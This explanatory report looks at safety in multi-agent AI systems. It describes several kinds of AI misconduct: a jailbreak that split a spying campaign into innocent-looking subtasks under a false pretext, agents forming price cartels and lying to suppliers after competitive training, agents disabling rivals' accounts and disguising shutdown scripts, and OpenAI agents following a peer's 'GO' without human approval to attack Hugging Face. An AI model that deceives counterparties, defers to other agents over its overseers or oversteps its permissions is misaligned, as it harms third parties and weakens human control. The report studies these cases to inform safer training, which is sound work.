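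Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude acted as an orchestrator and assigned technical tasks to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the subagents couldn't see the wider purpose. The operators had also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

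The subagents therefore had too little context, and the orchestrator had been given false context. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), cites the campaign as a clear example of safe agents forming an unsafe system. That description fits the subagents better than the orchestrator, since the same lie might have worked on a single agent. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the subtasks, but it says the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, so the useful evidence came from many requests taken together.

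### What one clue is worth

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 purchasing jobs has a harmful goal, and that a subagent notices a clue, such as delivery to a private address, that is 20 times likelier under a harmful goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20 for each independent clue of this strength. If P is the probability of a harmful goal after n clues, then

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 20^{\,n}$$

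Suppose that 100 of a million jobs are harmful, and that each clue appears independently in 60% of harmful jobs and 3% of harmless ones. If a model refused every job with a given clue, about 0.2% of the jobs it refused would be harmful, compared with about 44% if it refused only jobs with three clues.

| The agent refuses when it sees | Harmful jobs refused | Harmless jobs refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
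|---|---|---|---|
| One particular clue | 60 | 29,997 | 0.2% |
| Two particular clues | 36 | 900 | 3.8% |
| All three clues | 22 | 27 | 44% |

A subagent that refuses on one clue turns away about 500 honest jobs for each harmful one. If three subagents each see a different clue, none of them can put the probability that the job is harmful above 0.2%, however good its judgment. For an agent that sees all three clues, the probability rises to 44%. Refusing on all three clues would still miss 78 of the 100 harmful jobs, and more than half of the refusals would be wrong, so checking makes more sense than refusing outright.

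Refusing on one clue is still worthwhile if letting a harmful job through is more than 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is plausible for a chemical weapon but not for petty fraud.

The 44% also depends on the clues being independent, and they often won't be. For example, a pesticide laboratory in a converted farmhouse might innocently produce all three. If, once the first clue is known, the second and third are each only twice as likely under a harmful goal as under a harmless one, the combined factor is 20 × 2 × 2 = 80, and the probability falls to 0.8%.

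### What training can change

Training can teach agents to pass on, ask for, or use information, but it can't make up for information that is missing. The table lists four behaviors a developer could train.

| Behavior | Who must see what | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator refuses to plan a harmful goal | The orchestrator must see the whole goal | Tests of existing models as orchestrators |
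| Orchestrator passes honest context down | The subagent must see what its subtask is for | Tests of existing models with and without the original instruction |
| Subagent asks for the purpose | The subagent must see a clue, and somebody who knows the purpose must answer | Training on related choices, such as asking for approval |
| Model judges a sequence of requests | The judge must see all the requests that serve one goal | Training on conversations with one user |

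No published study appears to train an orchestrator and its subagents on split harmful goals and then test them together. Existing training results come from simpler settings.

### Refusing to plan the goal

The orchestrator usually knows more about the goal than any subagent, and its refusals matter more in practice. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested desktop computer agents on 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless and the danger comes from the surroundings or the result, such as a phishing page or a document full of passwords. In the CoAct-1 system, the orchestrator made almost all the refusals before delegating anything. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as the subagent, refused very rarely.

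The researchers then varied how much work a GPT-5 orchestrator handed over at a time, using 80 of the tasks. The orchestrator refused 5 tasks when each subtask could take at most 2 steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as one subtask of up to 20 steps. Ding and colleagues think writing out the whole job exposed the risk. A developer could therefore train the orchestrator to write a complete plan and judge it before delegating. Still, 15 refusals in 80 is a weak defense, and the subagent refused only 2 more.

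Orchestrators also miss harmful goals that sound routine. In the planner experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to plan 46.7% of bluntly harmful requests but only 8.9% of the versions reworded as office work. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 13.5% to 1.1%. Training an orchestrator only on blunt requests would probably not fix this. Many of the harmful goals in its training data should therefore read like ordinary work.

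*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a robot planning system in which a separate agent judges the state of the world that a goal would bring about before planning starts. This judge also looks for hazards from combining parts that are acceptable individually. The planner explains why its plan is safe, but the system keeps this explanation from the judge. The system involves no new training, but a developer could use a similar judge to label harmful goals in an orchestrator's training data.

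None of this helps when the person with the harmful goal splits it into subtasks themselves, as in the work by Jones and colleagues, because the models never receive the goal.

### Passing the purpose down

Ding and colleagues also measured how much seeing only subtasks reduces a subagent's refusals. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but never as a subagent, then ran Sonnet alone on them again with different inputs.

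| What Sonnet received | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| The orchestrator's full list of subtasks | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Sonnet reconstructed from that list | 86.1% |

The list of subtasks left out something that had made the danger recognizable, and Sonnet couldn't infer it from reading them all together. The measured gap is probably too large, because the researchers selected tasks that already showed this pattern. They also replaced the original instruction with the subtasks, whereas a real subagent could receive both.

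Arora and colleagues attribute their results on SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, to a similar loss of context. Magentic-One, which gives its subagents single actions such as clicking a button, ran 66.4% of the tasks without a refusal from any agent. A centralized LangGraph system, which gives its subagents larger pieces of work, ran 30.4% without a refusal. But the detailed results suggest that the orchestrators explain more of this difference. The LangGraph orchestrator stopped 52.4% of tasks, while the Magentic-One orchestrator stopped 3.1%. Subagents in both systems stopped about a third of the remaining tasks. Those remaining in LangGraph may have been harder to recognize as harmful, so this comparison neither shows nor rules out an effect of small subtasks.

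To train an orchestrator to pass context down, a developer could have a second model read only the message to the subagent and state what the manager wants. The orchestrator would earn a reward when this statement matched the manager's request. This proposal needs care because subagents that know less may refuse less, so a reward for finished tasks could teach the orchestrator to leave out the purpose. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-5's orchestrator already sent cleaned-up instructions in most of their harmful tasks.

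A simpler option is to have the software attach the manager's original request to every subtask. This prevents the orchestrator from rewording the request, but it doesn't help if the manager lies, and it shows every subagent information that it may not need.

### Asking for the purpose

A subagent should ask about a task's purpose only when the answer could change what it does. The answer could determine whether it orders a restricted chemical, for example, but wouldn't affect an order of printer paper.

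The closest work on training agents is by Sha and colleagues, whose models learned to ask for a yes or no before sensitive actions. Other methods train models to assess a request but don't give them the option of asking what it is for. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains an agent to plan, check the plan's safety where needed, and then act or refuse at each step. Refusal is one of the agent's tools, so the agent chooses directly between refusing and making the harmful tool call. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a chat model to assess the user's intent at every turn and decide whether to comply or refuse before it replies. In one version, the model can also steer the user toward something safe. Adding "ask what this is for" to these choices would be a small change, but its effect is unknown.

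When the model asks about intent, it must also use the answer consistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives models the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, and some changed their behavior after minor rewording. A training set that teaches models to ask therefore needs to pair the same instruction with several answers, including evasive ones.

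Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that subagents can be more careful when told to be. Instructing them to evaluate the task independently cut compliance with reworded harmful tasks from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek-Chat. Liu and colleagues did not run their harmless control tasks with this instruction, so it may simply have made the models more reluctant to do any task.

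The safe-completion training by Yuan and colleagues lets a model give a general answer to a question that has both good and bad uses, without guessing at intent. It doesn't solve the splitting problem, because when a harmful goal is split into orders for six harmless ingredients, each correct order gets a full safety score.

### Judging a sequence of requests

Researchers have trained models to judge sequences, though mostly in chats. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) fine-tuned a separate moderator model on human-labeled conversations. The moderator looks for malicious intent spread over several turns and warns the main model, which reduced the attack success rate by 51.2%. *TRACE* instead trains the main model to extract cues from the conversation and score two competing hypotheses about the user's intent before choosing an action, much like the calculation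 with clues above.

Both methods need the whole conversation. Six subagents that each get one order don't share a conversation, so a defense first has to collect their requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) trains a search model to find earlier requests from other sessions that serve the same intent, even if they look different. A classifier then judges the requests together. The paper presents the search as only one part of a defense.

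Sun and colleagues show how much a defender depends on grouping requests correctly. They assumed an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request provides, and attackers that try only once. When honest requests came from stable, recognizable groups and attacks came from new ones, the defender could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests for the same parts. When everybody's requests came from new identities, it had to block 17.5% of them. A defender that could see who combined the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

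Realistic defenses did much worse. Sun and colleagues tested eight, including adapted versions of published ones, and allowed them to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, no defense within those limits reduced the attack success rate below 97.6%. Retries also helped attackers beat the ideal defender. Even when honest groups were recognizable, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

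A company that runs its own agents can do better by putting the same job number on every order that comes from one request and giving a judge the full list. If the poisoner spreads the purchases over several jobs, the judge can also group orders by manager or delivery address. The judge still would not see purchases from other companies.

Even when a model is given the right requests to examine, it can misjudge whether they are enough to complete a harmful task. Sun and colleagues asked a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to make this judgment about small sets of requests. Its AUROC was 0.758, and a threshold that caught every complete set also wrongly flagged 48.3% of the incomplete ones. The model wasn't trained specifically for this judgment, which is probably where training could help most.

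The judge also has to act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a "harm window", which runs from an agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that accomplishes the goal. If the judge recognizes the poison only after the last ingredient ships, it is too late. Purchasing software can hold the orders until the judge has checked the whole list, but an agent that needs the result of each step before taking the next can't hold all its actions for one check.

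### Lies and delays

The obvious objection to asking people for their purpose is that those with harmful goals will lie, while everyone else has to stop and explain. The espionage campaign supports the first concern, since the operators gave Claude a false purpose and it complied.

An explanation is useful evidence only to the extent that the agent can check it. In the earlier example, the agent has seen three clues and puts the probability of a harmful goal at 44%. Suppose that 99% of honest managers and 90% of dishonest ones give a plausible explanation. Hearing one lowers the probability only to 42%, so the agent should stay almost as cautious as before. Now suppose the agent instead looks for the buyer's license in a database that the manager can't edit, and that 95% of honest buyers and 5% of dishonest ones have one. Finding the license lowers the probability to 4%, and not finding it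 raises the probability to 94%. These figures are invented, but even if they changed a lot, the record would still be stronger evidence than the manager's claim.

A stated purpose has some value even when nobody can check it immediately, because the judge of the whole sequence can compare it with later orders. If a manager says that a solvent is for cleaning glassware and then orders five ingredients that cleaning doesn't require, the judge can see that the orders don't fit the stated purpose.

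The delay depends on how often the agent asks. In the example with a million jobs, asking after one particular clue would interrupt about 30,000 honest jobs. Waiting for a second clue would reduce that to about 900, but the agent would never question 64 of the 100 harmful jobs. A developer can require fewer clues for restricted chemicals than for office supplies, and should count questions as well as refusals when measuring how much the training hinders honest work.

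## Checking what competitive training does to honesty and safety

Training the ordering subagent to win negotiations may also teach it to lie. Developers have good reasons to want such training, because an agent that bargains badly or believes a swindler costs its owner money. But they need to check whether it also changes how honest the model is and what it refuses. (Training for cooperation carries a different risk, that agents defer too much to one another, which the next section covers.)

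### How a score can reward lying

Suppose two companies' agents want the same discounted batch of solvent, and the supplier sells it to whichever makes the better case. The ordering subagent gets 1 point for winning and 0 for losing. It can cite real prices from other suppliers or invent a lower one. Against an honest rival, real prices win half the contests and invented prices win 60%. If the subagent lies in a share p of its contests, its average score is

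$$0.5\,(1-p) + 0.6\,p = 0.5 + 0.1\,p$$

The more it lies, the higher it scores, although the score never mentions lying.

A simple way to train on such a score is to have the model write two messages for each contest and then fine-tune it on the winner. If a lie beats an honest message with probability w, the share of lies among the winning messages is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

The first term covers contests in which both messages are lies, and the second covers those in which only one is a lie and it wins. If w is 0.6 and the model imitates the winners perfectly, the share of messages that are lies rises from 5% to about 6% after one round, 25% after ten and more than half after sixteen.

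Competitive training doesn't always increase lying. If the supplier checks quotes, so that a lie wins only 40% of the time, the same training reduces lying from 5% to about 4% in the first round. Training with a simulated supplier that can't check quotes will therefore produce more lying than training with a real one that can.

### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models in almost exactly this way. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign statements from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personas. For each source text, the model being trained wrote two messages, and each simulated person commented on both and picked one.

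El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with two methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience picked, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments, which may show it which parts of a message worked. The loss for text feedback is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big]$$

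Here, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, and tᵢ is the comment from audience member i. El and Zou set λ to 1, and setting it to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning.

They trained each model for one pass through 1,024 source texts, then compared it with its untrained version on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. In the table, a win rate of 50% means no improvement over the untrained model, and each pair of win rates lists rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

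| Task and model | Win rates | Misconduct | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
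| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows. The paper's abstract gives the changes in relative terms, which makes them look larger. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the marketing figure is for Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from a single trained model.

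The 14.0% rise is also very uncertain. Flagged pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole rise comes from the first round of judging. The result for Qwen on social media is much more certain, because flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 and the counts varied little between rounds.

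The results also don't fit the idea that models lie more simply because lies win. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. Rejection fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 41, but in the formula above, one round of selection can't quite double the share of lies even if a lie always wins. Something else probably contributed. For example, the model may have learned a more specific, news-like style and made up figures to fit it.

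### How El and Zou measured misconduct

To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This catches real errors, such as a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78. But it could also flag a candidate's promise to work "24/7", and it misses any false claim without a number. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which aren't dishonest in themselves.

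The question for sales was odder because GPT-4o had to judge whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, not whether it contradicted the product description. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches and on 88 of 100 messages overall. But half of the reviewed messages were examples of misconduct, which was rare in most of the experiment's tasks. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, there would be about 10 false alarms in 1,024 pitches, a large share of the 23 to 27 it flagged for Llama. The human review included only ten honest pitches, too few to rule out that error rate.

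The simulated audience is another weak point. Its personas came from a dataset of character biographies, and the paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The gains in success persisted, and misrepresentation and populism still rose by an average of 18% and 19% respectively, in relative terms. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

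El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of Llama's pitches for 49 products. The people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made many of them. The participants also saw only the pitches and couldn't check them against the products. The results therefore support the gain in persuasiveness, but not the claim that real customers would reward misrepresentation. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims.

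The paper also argues that simulated customers will be realistic where software does the buying. The ordering subagent is that kind of customer. But each model in the experiment wrote one message to an audience that couldn't reply, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from bargaining with another agent over many rounds.

### Training that Anthropic removed from Claude

The main case from a deployed model involves such bargaining. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to Epoch AI. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. A lie that saves money raises the score in both versions.

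*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that in these simulations, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better in Vending-Bench, but it earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

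The model's behavior improved only partly. Anthropic's account of the test mentions no clear instances of the earlier misconduct, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it identified its plan as possible collusion but went ahead on the grounds that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate by message.

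Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, so the comparison can't show which one caused the dishonesty.

| | Without adversarial-agent training | With adversarial-agent training |
|---|---|---|
| **Without business training** | Opus 4.8 | No published result |
| **With business training** | No published result | Opus 4.7 |

If b is the effect of business training on the rate of dishonesty, a is the effect of adversarial-agent training, and i is any extra effect of combining them, then even in the best case the comparison measures only the total:

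$$D_{\text{4.7}} - D_{\text{4.8}} = b + a + i$$

A developer's next step depends on which training caused each effect. If business training caused all of the dishonesty and adversarial-agent training provided all of the resistance to scams, the developer should drop the business training and keep the adversarial-agent training. But practice against cheats may instead have taught the model to cheat back. The two models also differ in other ways, which could account for part of the gap. Anthropic says it investigates the effects of different training environments, so it may have better evidence internally, but it published no figures for this case. A clean test would start from one model, train a copy for each cell of the table, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

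### Later Claude models

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation, which Opus 4.8 had largely dropped, returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies. It was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

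Opus 5, released in July 2026, averaged $11,182 when it ran the business alone, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Some of this behavior is hard to classify as misconduct. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15. Once they had agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the new price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The agreement was a price-fixing pact, so breaking it helped customers.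 A developer who penalizes every broken promise would train the subagent to keep price-fixing agreements too.

Opus 5 also had better overall scores than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the automated audit in Anthropic's system card. The audit and the business simulation can give different results because they test different behavior. The audit averages over about 3,200 sessions on many subjects, and one group of its honesty measures covers misleading users. A lie to a supplier wouldn't necessarily affect those measures. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment, and the review pointed out the audit's limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to add such settings.

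In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Profit is therefore a poor guide to how much a model deceives, and developers have to measure deception separately.

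The newest result is harder to interpret because the model suspected a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's published paper about how the test works. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a setup and doubted that its trading partners were real. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its profits and conduct in this test are weak evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

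This sequence shows that competitive misconduct can disappear in one model and return in the next. Many things change between models, so we can't tell from the sequence whether business training brought the misconduct back.

### Collusion and sabotage in Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides more evidence of how existing models behave, though it doesn't test what training caused the behavior. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Once they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

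When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Honest sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price, though it would be close to cost. A developer who runs this test should therefore record both whether prices match and how far they stay above the wholesale price.

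In a second experiment, three copies of a Claude model worked on the same server for four hours. Each had instructions to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Nobody told them to compete. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's.

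Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, while most of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so a truce doesn't show that the agents behaved well throughout. Anthropic had removed the competitive training environment that contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty, but Opus 4.8 still planned to disguise one of its shutdown scripts as a system health monitor, so removing one such environment evidently doesn't prevent deception in every conflict between agents.

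A developer should run tests like these before and after competitive training. Otherwise, misconduct that the model already showed could look like an effect of the training.

### Refusals can weaken without competition

Training on ordinary agent tasks can also weaken a model's safety behavior. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on tasks such as web navigation and code generation. The models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. The researchers countered this by starting the agents' responses with automatically chosen phrases that steer them toward refusing harmful requests, and the agents still performed well on harmless tasks.

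The effect varies in strength. In the *AgentDoG 1.5* experiment, training on harmless tool-use data alone barely changed the model's refusal rate, though that rate was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

If an ordering subagent refuses less often after training on a thousand negotiations, the cause could be the reward for winning or the practice in using tools. To separate the two, the developer could train another copy on the same negotiations but reward it for something unrelated to winning, such as filling in the order form correctly. Only the difference in refusal rates between the two copies would measure the effect of competition.

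### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to make misconduct lower the score. In the solvent example, suppose a checker detects a share d of lies, wrongly flags a share f of honest messages, and deducts λ points each time it flags one. Lying stops paying when

$$\lambda\,(d - f) > 0.1$$

If the checker catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, a deduction of 0.13 points is enough. If it catches only 10% of lies at the same false-flag rate, the deduction has to exceed 1.25 points. If it never detects some kind of lie, no deduction will discourage that kind, and training will favor it over the kinds the checker catches.

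Luo and colleagues penalized accepting unchecked work in *PROVE*, and their result shows that a penalty can succeed when a program can check the behavior. A program can also check for an invented quote by searching the subagent's records. A misleading hint is much harder to check. El and Zou suggest running misconduct checks during training, but they didn't test this, and they warn that no set of individual checks can cover every kind of misconduct.

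A developer can also mix safety data into the competitive training. *AgentDoG 1.5* found that adding safety data to ordinary tool-use data greatly increased refusals but lowered the model's performance on one test of workplace tasks. The experiment didn't measure whether the model lied to other agents. For the ordering subagent, the added data should include negotiations in which the honest message is the right response even though it loses. The competitive reward will continue to favor dishonesty when it wins, so a ratio of safety data to competitive data that works early in training may not work later.

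Limiting how far the model can move from its earlier version is less specific. The usual method subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original models from the reward. With two possible actions, the best policy under this rule has these odds of lying:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,0.1/\beta}$$

If the original model lies 5% of the time, the trained one lies about 28% of the time when β is 0.05 and 7% when β is 0.25. The limit makes the increase in lying smaller but doesn't reverse it. The model also learns more slowly any honest tactic that improves the win rate by the same 10 points. This fits Kaczér and colleagues' finding, cited by El and Zou, that such a limit reduces misalignment from fine-tuning but also degrades performance. The method makes most sense when the original model is already honest and the developer needs only a modest gain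 in bargaining skill.

Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8 supports removing the environment altogether, but also shows the downside. An intermediate option would be to keep the adversarial suppliers but reward the subagent only for spotting their false claims, not for the price it gets. It could then practice resisting scams without learning that lying earns reward. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training that improves business skills while keeping behavior ethical, but it didn't describe the method.

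Testing saved versions of a model during training can show when its honesty starts to decline. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 5 throughout the later stages of training and reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase. Claude models read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the notable claims. The review found that the model often stated answers more confidently than its private reasoning justified, and sometimes described checks it had never done. These findings are evidence that such a review can uncover dishonesty, but they don't show that it prevents dishonesty.

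Small changes between one snapshot and the next are hard to detect. In the solvent example, one round of training raises lying from 5% to 6%. The developer would need about 9,000 negotiations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level. After ten rounds the rate is 25%, and about 50 negotiations with each version are enough to detect the change from the original model. The developer should therefore compare every snapshot with the original model as well as with the previous snapshot. The tests should use unpublished scenarios, since Fable 5.2 recognized the vending machine scenario. Some should include a supplier who tries to cheat, because a developer who measured only honesty would have seen Opus 4.8 as a clear improvement and missed that it had become easier to scam.

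## Checking what training for teamwork does to independent judgment

Training a model to work for other agents may teach it to do whatever they ask, just as training it to compete may teach it to deceive them. In subagent training, a model learns to carry out the tasks an orchestrator assigns. Developers use this training because agents can finish large jobs faster by sharing them, but it may give the model little practice in questioning another agent. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company after reading one another's messages. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of contacting one another began when it trained them for teamwork.

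### How delegation can reward deference

OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a few subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool, according to its technical report on the incident. In a simple version of such training, a grader scores the finished job, and every contributing agent receives that score as its reward.

Suppose a subagent ought to question a share b of its assignments. Questioning one costs it c points, because it takes time, and carrying out a bad one costs it ℓ points. If questioning always exposes a bad assignment, then questioning every assignment pays only when

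$$b\,\ell > c$$

If a finished job earns 1 point, each question loses 0.02 points and one assignment in a thousand is bad, asking raises the subagent's expected score only if the penalty for obeying a bad assignment exceeds 20 points. If the orchestrator never gives a bad assignment during training, or the grader looks only at the finished job, the expected penalty for obeying is zero and the subagent scores highest by never asking.

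The reward may also fail to teach the model whom to obey. If every request in training comes from an orchestrator, a model that follows only its orchestrator earns the same score as one that does what any agent asks. The two behave differently only when another agent makes a request, such as a sales agent writing to the ordering subagent.

### The agents on the message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

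METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on six days at OpenAI's offices. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

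The agents soon began assigning work to one another. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 of them had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also posted commands such as HOLD, VETO and GO, which others often followed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case of one agent deferring to another. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, recognized that it had no permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although no human had approved anything.

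METR describes an agent that promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but agreed again after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that continued an attack it knew was outside its task, partly because its peers were doing the same.

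A few agents left the board after judging the activity unethical, and one rejected a proposal to email a real person for access to data. But according to Axios, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

### What OpenAI traces to training

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. In the alignment chapter of its technical report, OpenAI makes a narrower claim. It attributes the improvised communication to training with the collaboration tool, in which agents benefit from working together, but doesn't say that this training made agents obey one another.

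In its shorter account, OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as a separate problem and says the agents didn't consistently distrust such goals, but it doesn't name subagent training as the cause. Anderson also draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, where the company may have said more. One researcher told METR that collaboration training could explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

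OpenAI enabled delegation in only some training samples and meant to keep agents apart in most settings. In rare cases, agents without the collaboration tool still found one another. One agent would leave a note in shared storage, often as a memory aid, and another would find it and infer that it could collaborate there. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behavior. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

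The research model had also trained while an earlier unauthorized message board was running, so it may have learned directly to use such boards. Transfer from the official tool could have started the habit without being the main reason it was so strong by July.

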